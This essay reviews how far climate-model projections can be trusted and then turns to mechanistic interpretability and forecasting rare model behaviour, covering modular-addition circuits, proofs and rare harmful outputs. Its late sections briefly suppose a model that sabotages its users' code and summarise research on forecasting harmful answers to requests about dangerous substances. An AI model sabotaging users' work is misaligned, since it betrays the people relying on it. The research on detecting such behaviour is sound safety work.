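The less scientists trust an ensemble of models, the less they should assert in a projection based on it. In its 2013 report, the IPCC projected that with very high emissions the world would warm by 2.6 to 4.8°C between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. These figures are the 5–95% range of the models, so about 90% of the model results would fall between them.

The simplest approach is to treat the share of models that give a result as the probability of that result. The IPCC instead called the range only "likely" (at least 66%). Stainforth and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the spread of an ensemble gives a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty, since other models might extend it. The philosophers Joel Katzav and Gregor Betz read model results as possibilities. The table shows how someone holding each view would report the range.

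| View | Report |
|---|---|
| Precise probabilities | There is a 90% chance of warming between 2.6 and 4.8°C, a 5% chance of less and a 5% chance of more. |
| IPCC, 2013 | There is at least a 66% chance of warming between 2.6 and 4.8°C. |
| Lower bound on the range | Scientists cannot rule out any warming between 2.6 and 4.8°C, and perhaps not values outside that range either. |
| Possibilities | Warming of 2.6°C and warming of 4.8°C are both possible as far as anyone knows. The models do not show which is more probable. |

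Planners benefit most from precise probabilities, which let them weigh the cost of a higher flood barrier against the damage it would probably prevent. But in 2015 Wendy Parker and the climate scientist James Risbey warned against false precision, arguing that scientists reporting uncertainty should express what they believe, including the risk of surprises. If scientists suspect that all their models omit something, they don't know enough to give "a 5% chance of more than 4.8°C". Bradley, Frigg and colleagues also point out in *Philosophy of Climate science* that CMIP's ensembles are only "ensembles of opportunity".

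### What the IPCC's downgrade implies

The IPCC kept the models' range but lowered its probability because it knew the ensemble did not cover every source of error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean that experts put the chance that the models were substantially wrong, even about global temperature, at tens of percent or more. Strictly, "at least 66%" means only that the chance of warming outside the range is at most 34%, but the panel would presumably have chosen a stronger word if it had thought that chance was below 10%.

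If the model results follow a bell curve centred on 3.7°C, a 90% range of 2.6 to 4.8°C implies a standard deviation of 0.67°C. Downgrading the probability of that range to 66% raises the standard deviation to 1.15°C. An independent error shared by the models, with a standard deviation of 0.94°C, would account for the increase, since 0.67² + 0.94² ≈ 1.15². The chance of exceeding 4°C rises only from 33 to 40%, but the chance of exceeding 4.8°C more than triples, from 5 to 17%. The downgrade therefore matters most to people planning for the worst cases, though the IPCC's wording doesn't include a figure for those cases.

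Frigg and colleagues tried a related remedy in their casino. They set a minimum probability for every outcome, which limited the payout when an event with a very low model probability happened. With a minimum of 0.05, two of the nine gamblers still made money, and with 0.2 none did. The resulting figures are no longer probabilities, because they can add up to more than 1. If an event has a 95% chance in the model, the casino uses 0.95 for the event happening and 0.2 for it not happening, which adds up to 1.15.

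The group found a suitable minimum by checking the results against the true law. Climate scientists have no such check, so the IPCC had to use expert judgement to choose 66%. This is a weakness, but leaving the figure at 90% would also have meant judging that the models share no important error.

### Whether possibilities say enough

Under the two more cautious views, scientists avoid giving a number that nobody can justify, but they still need a reason to take model results seriously. Betz pointed out that climate models rest on assumptions known to be false, so what happens in a model may not be possible in the real world. Betz's proposed answer is that a model may be close enough to a credible world for its results to count as possible. Bradley and colleagues raise similar questions about the lower bound. They ask why scientists cannot rule out the results inside it, and what those results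 show about the range of uncertainty if they are not genuine possibilities.

A more practical objection to giving only possibilities came from the UKCP09 team, which thought that a range would be "of limited use" without some indication of which outcomes were more likely. A city could prepare for both 2.6 and 4.8°C, but it would be wasteful to spend as much on a remote possibility as on a probable one. Bradley and colleagues add that some formal decision-making methods do not work at all if the range may be incomplete. Other methods do not need a single probability for each outcome. A planner can look for a reservoir design that performs acceptably under every probability estimate worth considering, or use storylines, which describe how a future might unfold without giving it a detailed probability.

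Reporting only possibilities would also leave out some of what scientists know about global temperature. A report that listed climate sensitivities of 1°C and 3°C as possible would be accurate, but much less informative than the evidence from the last ice age allows.

In 2022, Dethier defended the use of statistics on ensembles. On his view, researchers may treat a set of models like a sample if they can show, as in any other statistical work, that their assumptions describe how the data relate to what they want to estimate. Whether they can show this will vary from case to case. For the range of 2.6 to 4.8°C, they would have to justify a figure for the shared error, such as the 0.94°C calculated above, rather than assume it is zero.

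This seems the most reasonable position, because it lets the form of a projection depend on the evidence for each variable. In 2021 the IPCC called its similar range, 2.4 to 4.8°C, "very likely" (at least 90%), and by then its confidence in projections of global temperature no longer depended on the ensemble alone. Projections of summer rainfall in London have no comparable independent evidence, so for now a set of possible changes, each with an explanation of what would cause it, is probably easier to defend than a probability for every 25-kilometre square.

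## How climate extrapolations have fared when checked

Climate scientists have published projections of global temperature since the early 1970s, so the earliest are now old enough to check. Checking them avoids the main weakness of a fit to the past, because nobody in 1975 could have tuned a model to the temperatures of 2000. It also allows a fairly direct comparison between extrapolating by mechanism and by sampling, although only over a few decades and a modest amount of warming.

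### Seventeen old projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections with the warming that followed. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both a path of future temperature and the carbon dioxide concentrations behind it, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. The other three came from the IPCC's first three reports. They compared each projection with five records of global temperature, from the projection's publication to 2017 or its final year, whichever came first. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero.

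Ten of the 17 passed. Of the others, four had projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail this test for reasons unrelated to climate physics. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) points out that a model with perfect physics would still project the wrong warming if its makers had assumed 450 ppm of carbon dioxide in 2020, as some did. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared projected and observed warming per unit of human-caused forcing. They multiplied this ratio by 3.7 W/m², their figure for the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, to get an implied transient climate response. The constraints from past warming described earlier use a similar method.

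A projection's ratio of warming to forcing uses the model's values for both, while the observed ratio uses thermometer records and estimates of the forcing that actually occurred. A wrong guess about emissions changes a projection's warming and forcing together, so it largely cancels out of the ratio. The ratio therefore mainly reflects the model's response to forcing, which depends on its feedbacks and on how fast its ocean takes up heat. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

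The best-known case is the NASA model that James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. Its middle scenario, which Hansen's group thought the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. But forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than in reality, mainly because of methane and halocarbons (industrial gases such as CFCs). The model's response to forcing was therefore only about 21% too strong (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the margin of error. Part of that excess may arise because the model's figure is for air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the oceans, which lowers the trend by about 7%. Allowing for this would reduce the excess to about 13%.

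The correction can also lower a projection's score. The American climatologist J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection passed the plain comparison but failed the corrected one. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than projecting no change, it scored 0.91 for temperature over time but 0.41 for the response to forcing. Several other projections from the 1970s had the same flaw to a lesser degree. They assumed that the air warms immediately when forcing increases, ignoring the ocean's delay, so their response was too strong. They also counted only carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too weak. These errors cancelled, leaving the projected temperatures about right. Because of cases like these, the average score was 0.69 by both measures, even though more projections passed after the correction.

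The 17 results are not all independent, since three came from Hansen's 1988 model. Two of its scenarios passed the corrected test, and the third, in which forcing hardly changes after 2000, failed. The physics was the same in all three, so the failure probably comes from the measure, which assumes that warming follows forcing without delay. A planet keeps warming for years after its forcing levels off, and this inflates the ratio of warming to forcing.

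### What a trend would have given

A forecast of no change is a weak baseline. Someone extrapolating by sampling would instead have continued the recent trend. In the early 1970s that would have meant wrongly predicting further cooling, because scientists thought the world had been cooling for several decades. By contrast, the British meteorologist J. S. Sawyer's 1972 projection scored 0.83 on both measures. By the 1990s the warming was well under way, and anyone who extended the trend would probably have done quite well without any physics. The early projections are therefore the best evidence for the value of knowing the mechanism, although their errors also cancelled most often.

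The test extended only a short way into new conditions. Between 1970 and 2017 the world warmed by less than 1°C. By the logarithmic formula given earlier, the whole rise in carbon dioxide from 278 to 427 ppm produces about 62% as much forcing as a doubling would. High-emissions scenarios for 2100 go well beyond a doubling.

A changing feedback could easily go undetected over such a range. Suppose that on one planet each degree of warming always increases the heat loss by 1.3 W/m², while on another this figure falls by 0.05 with each degree. After 1°C of warming, the first planet loses an extra 1.30 W/m² and the second 1.275, a difference of 2% that no comparison of this kind could detect. With a forcing of 3.93 W/m² per doubling of carbon dioxide, the planets would eventually warm by 3.0 and 3.2°C if carbon dioxide doubled, and by 6.0 and 7.0°C if it quadrupled. The comparison also provides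 little evidence about processes that take centuries, such as the loss of ice sheets, and it covered only the global average temperature.

### Twenty-seven trends, graded

A later review, *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), summarised the research on 27 observed trends and gave each trend one of four grades. Most of the simulations it considered were of the past, run with the forcing that scientists believe occurred. The modellers already knew much of the record, so this is a weaker test than a forecast made in advance, but it covers far more of the climate than global temperature alone.

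| Grade | Meaning | Trends | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Most models get both the direction and the size right | 10 | Global temperature, total water vapour in the atmosphere, marine heatwaves |
| Partial success | The direction and pattern are right but the size is not | 7 | Earth's energy imbalance, the contrast in rainfall between wet and dry parts of the tropics |
| Discrepancy | Models and observations disagree | 6 | The pattern of sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific, humidity near the ground in arid regions |
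| Uncertain | Natural variability or poor data prevent a verdict, or the models may be right for the wrong reason | 4 | The strength of the Hadley circulation (air that rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics), winter storms in the southern hemisphere |

As the ozone layer thinned, the belt of westerly winds around Antarctica moved towards the pole. Models reproduced this shift and correctly showed it pausing once ozone began to recover. This success illustrates the difference between mechanism and sampling especially well, because someone who had only the record of the winds would have expected the shift to continue.

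In climate models, humidity near the ground in arid regions rises almost as fast as the Clausius–Clapeyron relation allows, but observations show no rise on average. The relation is sound, but it only limits how much vapour the air can hold. The actual amount also depends on how much water is available to evaporate. The models get the increase right for the atmosphere as a whole, where the oceans provide plenty of water.

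The clearest discrepancy is in the tropical Pacific, where the temperature difference between west and east has grown, while most models predicted it would shrink. Of 495 simulations covering 1979 to 2023, only one had a trend as large as the central observational estimate, and only 20 exceeded the lowest estimate. Model runs with less warming in the eastern Pacific also warm less globally. The real eastern Pacific has warmed very little, yet the globe has warmed more than that relation implies. The models therefore produce roughly the right global temperature with the wrong pattern of warming, so some other error may be compensating.

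### Five reasons for a mismatch

A mismatch does not always mean that a model is wrong. Simpson and colleagues list five possible reasons:

1. The models respond incorrectly to the forcing.
2. The models misrepresent natural variability, for example by making it too small, so that their runs don't cover what could have happened.
3. Researchers gave the models the wrong forcing.
4. The observations contain errors, or their stated uncertainty is too small.
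5. Researchers compared models and observations in an unsuitable way.

Unsuitable comparisons have misled researchers before. An earlier study found that the coldest winter temperatures in the northern middle latitudes were getting colder, contrary to the models, because the number of weather stations in the warmer, southern part of that zone had fallen and the average came increasingly from colder places. After researchers allowed for this, the observations showed slight warming, well within the models' range.

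In another case, models from CMIP's sixth round reproduced a weakening of northern summer storms that those from the fifth had not. The forcing may explain the difference, because the newer models used different figures for aerosols, but researchers have so far tested this explanation in only one model.

Agreement with observations can also mislead. In the fifth round, the only simulations that lost as much Arctic sea ice as was observed had warmed too much, so judging by sea ice alone would have favored the wrong models.

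The counts in the table are not a success rate. Simpson and colleagues suspect that discrepancies are easier to publish than successes, and anyone who checks enough variables, regions and periods will find some discrepancies by chance. The 27 trends were also not chosen to represent everything a planner might want to know.

### The energy imbalance

The Earth's energy imbalance matters more than most of the other partial successes, because it drives further warming. It has grown, as models projected, but much faster. *Earth is trapping much more heat than climate models forecast* (Sherwood, Meyssignac and Mauritsen, 2025) puts the average at about 0.6 W/m² in the mid-2000s and about 1.3 W/m² in recent years. Models typically forecast less than half of that change. *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades* (Mauritsen, Tsushima and colleagues) reports that the imbalance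 reached 1.8 W/m² in 2023, twice the predicted value.

Some of the five reasons are unlikely here. Satellites measure the radiation entering and leaving the planet, and thousands of floats track the heat accumulating in the ocean. Both show the energy imbalance increasing rapidly, so an error in the observations probably isn't the cause. Natural variability is harder to dismiss, since the imbalance fell again from the second half of 2023, during a strong El Niño. But Mauritsen and colleagues note that models could barely reproduce the trend up to 2020, and given the rise since then, they have little doubt that the trend now exceeds what natural variability in the models can produce.

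That leaves the forcing and the response. The planet has become less reflective, and there are two main explanations. Cleaner air may have left fewer aerosols to reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. In that case the models may be responding correctly to an incorrect forcing, much as Hansen's did. Or warming itself may be reducing cloud cover more than it does in the models, in which case future warming would be greater than they project. The 2020 limits on sulphur in shipping fuel can't be the whole explanation, because the imbalance was already growing faster before then.

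Seiji Yukimoto and colleagues compared 15 climate models with satellite data for 2001–2024 and found that the models underestimated how much sunlight the Earth absorbed, particularly after 2010 (Live Science, *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show*, 2026). Yukimoto suspects that the models misrepresent how clouds react to changes in aerosols. If aerosols are responsible, the growth of Earth's energy imbalance should slow as pollution levels stabilise, which can be checked over the coming years.

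Another approach is to infer the forcing from observations. *Observation-based estimate of Earth's effective radiative forcing* used models to learn how radiation varies with surface temperature, combined this with the observed temperature and imbalance, and inferred that forcing had grown by 0.71 ± 0.21 W/m² per decade since 2001. This can't settle the matter on its own, because if the models have the relation between temperature and radiation wrong, the inferred forcing will be wrong too.

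Hausfather's group could separate the forcing from the response because independent estimates of the forcing were good enough. The forcing behind the recent imbalance is still disputed, and the higher projections that Gyuleva's group derived from radiation trends depend heavily on how that dispute is resolved. Mauritsen and colleagues expect the imbalance to provide an early test of climate policy as well, because it should peak decades before temperature does if the world cuts emissions quickly. But they warn that within ten years only one satellite instrument may be left to measure it.

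### Whether small scales can be left to averages

In 2025 Tiffany Shaw and Bjorn Stevens proposed a common explanation for many of the regional failures, which the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology summarises in *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*. For sixty years, they argue, climate scientists have applied the laws of physics on the assumption that large-scale conditions determine the average effect of small-scale processes. Every parameterisation relies on this assumption. A cloud formula, for example, leaves out any effect that the arrangement of individual clouds in a grid cell has on the wider circulation.

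The assumption works well if influence runs mostly from large scales to small ones. But in the tropics, changes in the large-scale circulation grow out of instabilities at small and intermediate scales, and current models do not simulate this coupling. A model could therefore have an adequate formula for each part and still lack an important interaction. The error would appear first in regional climate, which depends on the winds, and would barely show in the global average. Shaw and Stevens see discrepancies accumulating particularly in the tropics.

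Shaw and Stevens do not think this undermines predictions of global warming. Those predictions rest on basic physics that does not require the details of small-scale motion, and they came true, including those from the 1967 column model, which had no winds. But Shaw and Stevens question whether that success extends to the local detail that planners need. In their 2026 slides, *Predicting climate change*, they argue that early successes made researchers confident that finer grids and faster computers would yield finer predictions, and that nobody has calibrated the stated uncertainty of regional predictions against observations.

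Shaw and Stevens's diagnosis is plausible but unproven, and they accept that the standard approach may yet explain many of the surprises. For the tropical Pacific, Simpson and colleagues describe two other hypotheses. One is that the models start from a faulty average climate in the region. The other is that they warm the Southern Ocean when it should have cooled slightly, and connect it too weakly to the tropics. Experiments offer some support for both. Using a finer grid in one model, CESM1, reduced its error in the Pacific, as Shaw and Stevens would expect. But a finer grid improves many processes at once, and nobody yet knows which improvement reduced the error.

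### Networks that learn the climate from data

Emulators are networks trained to reproduce a climate model's output with a small fraction of the computation. They extrapolate mostly by sampling, since they learn the relation between inputs and outputs from examples. Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, tested three emulators on climates outside their training data. Many emulators are trained on simulations of the future as well as the past, so testing them on future scenarios is not really out-of-distribution. The group therefore trained its networks to predict temperature and rainfall from four pollutants, including carbon dioxide, using only simulations of 1850 to 2014.

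They then tested the networks on 2015–2023 and on two scenarios running to 2100. Two of the networks, U-Net and ConvLSTM, build their predictions from local patterns on the map. The third, ClimaX, is a larger network that relates distant parts of the map directly and had already trained on a large collection of climate simulations. The table shows how much the error changed compared with the error on months from 1850–2014 that the group had held back. Each range covers two climate models.

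| Test | Temperature, U-Net and ConvLSTM | Temperature, ClimaX | Rainfall, all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | −3.6 to −1.3% | +2.6 to +4.8% | +0.4 to +5.2% |
| Low emissions, to 2100 | −4.2 to −1.9% | +4.2 to +4.6% | +1.9 to +4.8% |
| High emissions, to 2100 | −4.6 to −2.7% | +6.3 to +8.2% | +3.5 to +8.4% |

The two simpler networks predicted temperature slightly better in the new climates than in the old one, probably because temperature follows greenhouse gases steadily. Every network predicted rainfall less well in the new climates, and the decline was larger with higher emissions. ClimaX was the most accurate throughout, but its accuracy on temperature fell more than that of the others.

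These changes are small, but they are weak evidence that the networks extrapolate well. The networks' errors were between 0.8 and 1.1 even on familiar conditions, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators, so they had little accuracy to lose when the climate changed. The tests for 2100 also compared the networks with climate models rather than the real world, so a perfect score would only have shown that an emulator can reproduce a projection nobody has been able to check.

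Shaw's slides show a learned emulator matching the observed trend in humidity over the American Southwest from 1981 to 2021, which physics-based models get wrong. If the emulator's training data included those decades, this was a fit to known conditions and not an extrapolation. Researchers are still testing whether the emulator gets the right answer for the right reason.

### Whether built-in physics helps

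Stanley-Clamp and colleagues, who used the seasons as a stand-in for climate change, also tested networks that calculate the effect of clouds and other small-scale processes within a climate model. They took seven designs, including five of the best entries in a public competition, and trained each on a single season in a single region. They then tested the resulting 336 networks on the other three seasons.

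A network trained on winter might do badly in summer simply because summer weather is harder to predict. To allow for this, the group divided its error by that of a network trained on summer:

Relative error = error in summer after training on winter / error in summer after training on summer

A value of 1 means that the change of season did not increase the network's error. The more the test season differed from the training season, the higher the relative error, and this held across regions, designs and types of output, with some exceptions. The designs that had won the competition also showed this pattern, because the competition had tested them only on conditions like those in their training.

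The group then compared networks with a simple physical model of the sunlight and infrared radiation reaching the ground. It treats clear and cloudy skies separately, uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law for infrared radiation, and has only 38 adjustable numbers. Of everything they tested, this model lost the least accuracy when the season changed. But it was also the least accurate on the season used to fit it, because 38 numbers are too few to capture all the detail. So a model can extrapolate reliably and still be a poor choice for conditions that scientists have already sampled well.

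A compromise did better than either extreme. The group trained separate small networks for clear and cloudy skies, gave each only the inputs that matter physically in those conditions, and let it learn the formula from data. Together, these networks handled the change of season better than any of the others, and in familiar conditions they were considerably more accurate than the physical model. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which conditions to separate and which inputs to use, and did not require writing down the equations.

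The choice of inputs can matter even when a network's design stays the same. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues cite earlier work by Tom Beucler and others, who improved networks' performance in changed climates by converting the inputs into quantities whose relation to the output doesn't change with the climate. Relative humidity, which Manabe and Wetherald held fixed in 1967, shows why this could help. In a warmer world it stays within the range of the training data, while the absolute amount of water vapour rises above it.

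All of these improvements came from people who already understood the process. Meteorologists know that radiation behaves differently under clear and cloudy skies, and have good reason to think that this will still be true in 2100. For a process such as the clustering of tropical storms, nobody can yet say with the same confidence which conditions to separate or which relations will persist. The seasonal test cannot show this, because it covers only conditions that return every year.

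## Predicting a neural network from its internal computation

The networks that performed best after a change of season did so in large part because people already understood sunlight and clouds. Nobody has a comparable understanding of how a chatbot's weights turn a question into an answer, step by step.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify these steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. The paper lists predicting how models will act in situations nobody has seen as one of the field's aims.

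### Features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Each layer in turn updates these lists. Most language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. The other layers work on each list separately, using many small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, and adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by that activation, to the token's list. At the end, the model scores every possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability.

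A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform a task. Researchers look for circuits by dividing the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and changing that part to see whether the output changes as expected. Changing a part in this way is an intervention in Woodward's sense.

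Circuits are easier to find in some networks than in others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of the weights to zero during training, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then kept only the parts needed for a simple task. The remaining neurons often matched natural concepts, and a person could follow the few connections between them.

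Two networks can give the same output on every tested input and still differ on others, just as climate models that fit the past equally well can project different futures. Each network's weights determine its output on the untested inputs, so someone who worked out how they do this could predict that output.

A more ambitious goal is to show that a network has no mechanism for some bad behaviour, such as sabotaging its users' code. Developers who could show this would not have to imagine every situation that might trigger the behaviour. But showing that a mechanism is absent is much harder than finding one. A single unexamined circuit might be enough to produce the sabotage, so developers would have to understand nearly the whole network to rule it out.

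### Addition on a circle

Researchers have come close to such an account for a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 60 + 80 = 140, which leaves 27. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830.

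The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking".

By then the network was treating each number as a position on a circle, like the hours on a clock. It represents a number *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. Its middle layers combine the two inputs using standard identities:

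cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The final step scores each possible answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, the angle here is a whole number of turns only if *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, which means *c* is the correct answer. So the correct answer always gets the highest score.

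With a single value of *k*, two wrong answers would score 0.998, barely below the correct answer's 1. The network uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. All five cosines equal 1 at the correct answer, but their other peaks fall in different places. If the five counted equally, the correct answer to 60 + 80 would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 11 and 43, would score about 2.6. The numbers on either side of the correct answer, 26 and 28, would score about −2.0. The real network weights the five frequencies somewhat differently, but the highest-scoring wrong answer still scores only about half as much as the correct one.

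None of these steps depends on whether the pair (60, 80) was in the training data. The network needs only the angles for 60 and for 80, which it can learn from other pairs that include 60 or 80. We can therefore expect correct answers for the roughly 8,900 pairs left out of training. If the network had only memorised a table, we would have no reason to expect any. The mechanism also implies that a slightly damaged network should be more likely to confuse 27 with 11 or 43 than with 26 or 28, whereas a person doing the sum by hand would be more likely to be off by one.

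Nanda and colleagues tested the account by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing any other frequency did no harm. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, which is good evidence that the network uses them to compute its answers. But the simple description therefore performs better than the real network, so it omits something the network does. Anyone can confirm that the omission is harmless here by running all 12,769 pairs, but a chatbot has too many possible conversations to check this way.

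### Where the account of addition ends

The network has symbols only for the numbers 0 to 112, so the formula gives no prediction for inputs such as 113 or 200. The formula also does not cover sums of three numbers, because the account does not describe how the attention layer would process them.

Another network trained on the same task may also work differently. According to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can produce a different circuit. Simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for this task, while transformers used far fewer. The paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that these networks share. Even so, predicting what removing a particular frequency would do requires inspecting the specific network.

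The account did not predict the moment of grokking either. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the half-trained network would have done using only the five frequencies that the finished network uses. This measure improved over thousands of training passes while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat, so someone extrapolating from test results would have expected no progress. But the researchers could identify those frequencies only from the finished network, and they acknowledge that they could not have predicted the timing.

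Whether researchers find a simple mechanism can depend on how they analyse the network. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier mechanism than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to a method of analysis that suits addition but not multiplication. Every remainder except zero is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying remainders amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When researchers analysed the network in terms of these exponents, only a few frequencies mattered and the neurons fell into clear groups. If they had used only the earlier method, they might easily have concluded that the network had no simple mechanism. Researchers who look for a harmful mechanism in a large model and find none could be misled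 in the same way.

### Turning a mechanism into a proof

Researchers can sometimes turn an explanation of a small network into a mathematical guarantee of its performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, and the networks got 99.92% of them right on average.

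Each network has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down, so 50 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as 40. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The copying works well for numbers above about 6, and only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences contain no number larger than 6.

The group wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The strategies use the mechanism to avoid checking every sequence. Where the explanation is incomplete, they assume that the unexplained part lowers accuracy as much as it could. The table shows four of the strategies.

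| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network into three paths and check each one | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement in handling the unexplained part | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. For some of the strategies that need the least computation, the guarantee falls almost to zero. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so a low guarantee reflects a gap in the explanation or in the proof. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a general test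 of mechanistic explanations, and cites two later papers that use it.

The main obstacle to using the method on larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which changes a score by 0.1 in an unknown direction. If the directions are random, the total will typically be about 1. A proof has to allow for all 100 pointing the same way, for a total of 10. If the correct answer usually leads by 5, the network will almost never fail, but the proof guarantees nothing. Large models contain far more such effects and more layers in which they can combine.

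Proofs also require exact definitions of the behaviour and the inputs. The largest of four numbers is easy to define, but nobody has an equally exact definition of helping a user commit fraud. The guarantees in the table assume that all 16.8 million sequences are equally likely. The method can handle other distributions, but somebody has to specify them first.

### Descriptions that fit only familiar data

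Researchers usually simplify a network before they interpret it, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which its internal numbers vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks simplified this way still behave like the originals on unfamiliar inputs.

They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The network had to predict which bracket should close next. Its first layer appears to compute the nesting depth, and its second uses that depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The original networks were perfect on familiar patterns of brackets, nearly perfect on new patterns and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

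The group then simplified the numbers that the second layer uses to decide where to attend. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. With eight dimensions, the simplified network failed on some strings 11 and 12 levels deep that the original got right. It seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that mattered only in harder cases.

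Friedman and colleagues also simplified the network by making its second layer attend only to the bracket with the highest attention score, instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original network on new patterns but slightly outperformed it on deeper nesting. A researcher relying on it would therefore have overestimated the original network's performance on deeper nesting, rather than underestimating it as with the four-dimensional version.

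The problem also appeared in somewhat larger networks trained to complete Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java. The largest gaps came when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head seems to find earlier uses of a name and copy them, which requires more detail than the simplified version keeps.

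These results show why a good match on familiar data is weak evidence that a description covers the mechanism. The simplification keeps whatever varies most in the sample, but something that varies little there can matter on other inputs. Fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs may help, but researchers must know which inputs to include. Similarly, neuroscientists testing the retina with simple bars and grids could not have discovered that some of its cells respond only to an object moving differently from its background.

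In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic worry, that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty. This would catch many false explanations, but an explanation could pass such tests on familiar data and still fail in the way Friedman's group found.

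### Forecasting rare outputs from tests alone

Developers can also make forecasts without looking inside a model. A test with 1,000 queries may reveal no harmful answers, but a model in public use receives billions of queries, and some of those may produce one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring its probability of producing a harmful answer, even if that probability is one in a million. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

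Let *q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Their method assumes that for large *n*:

−log *q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ˢ

The constants *C* and *s* come from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability rises from −6 to −3, so its absolute value halves each time *n* grows tenfold. The formula forecasts a probability of about 3% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 18% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer could learn that a harmful answer is likely once the model is in use, although the worst query in the test almost never produced one.

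Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

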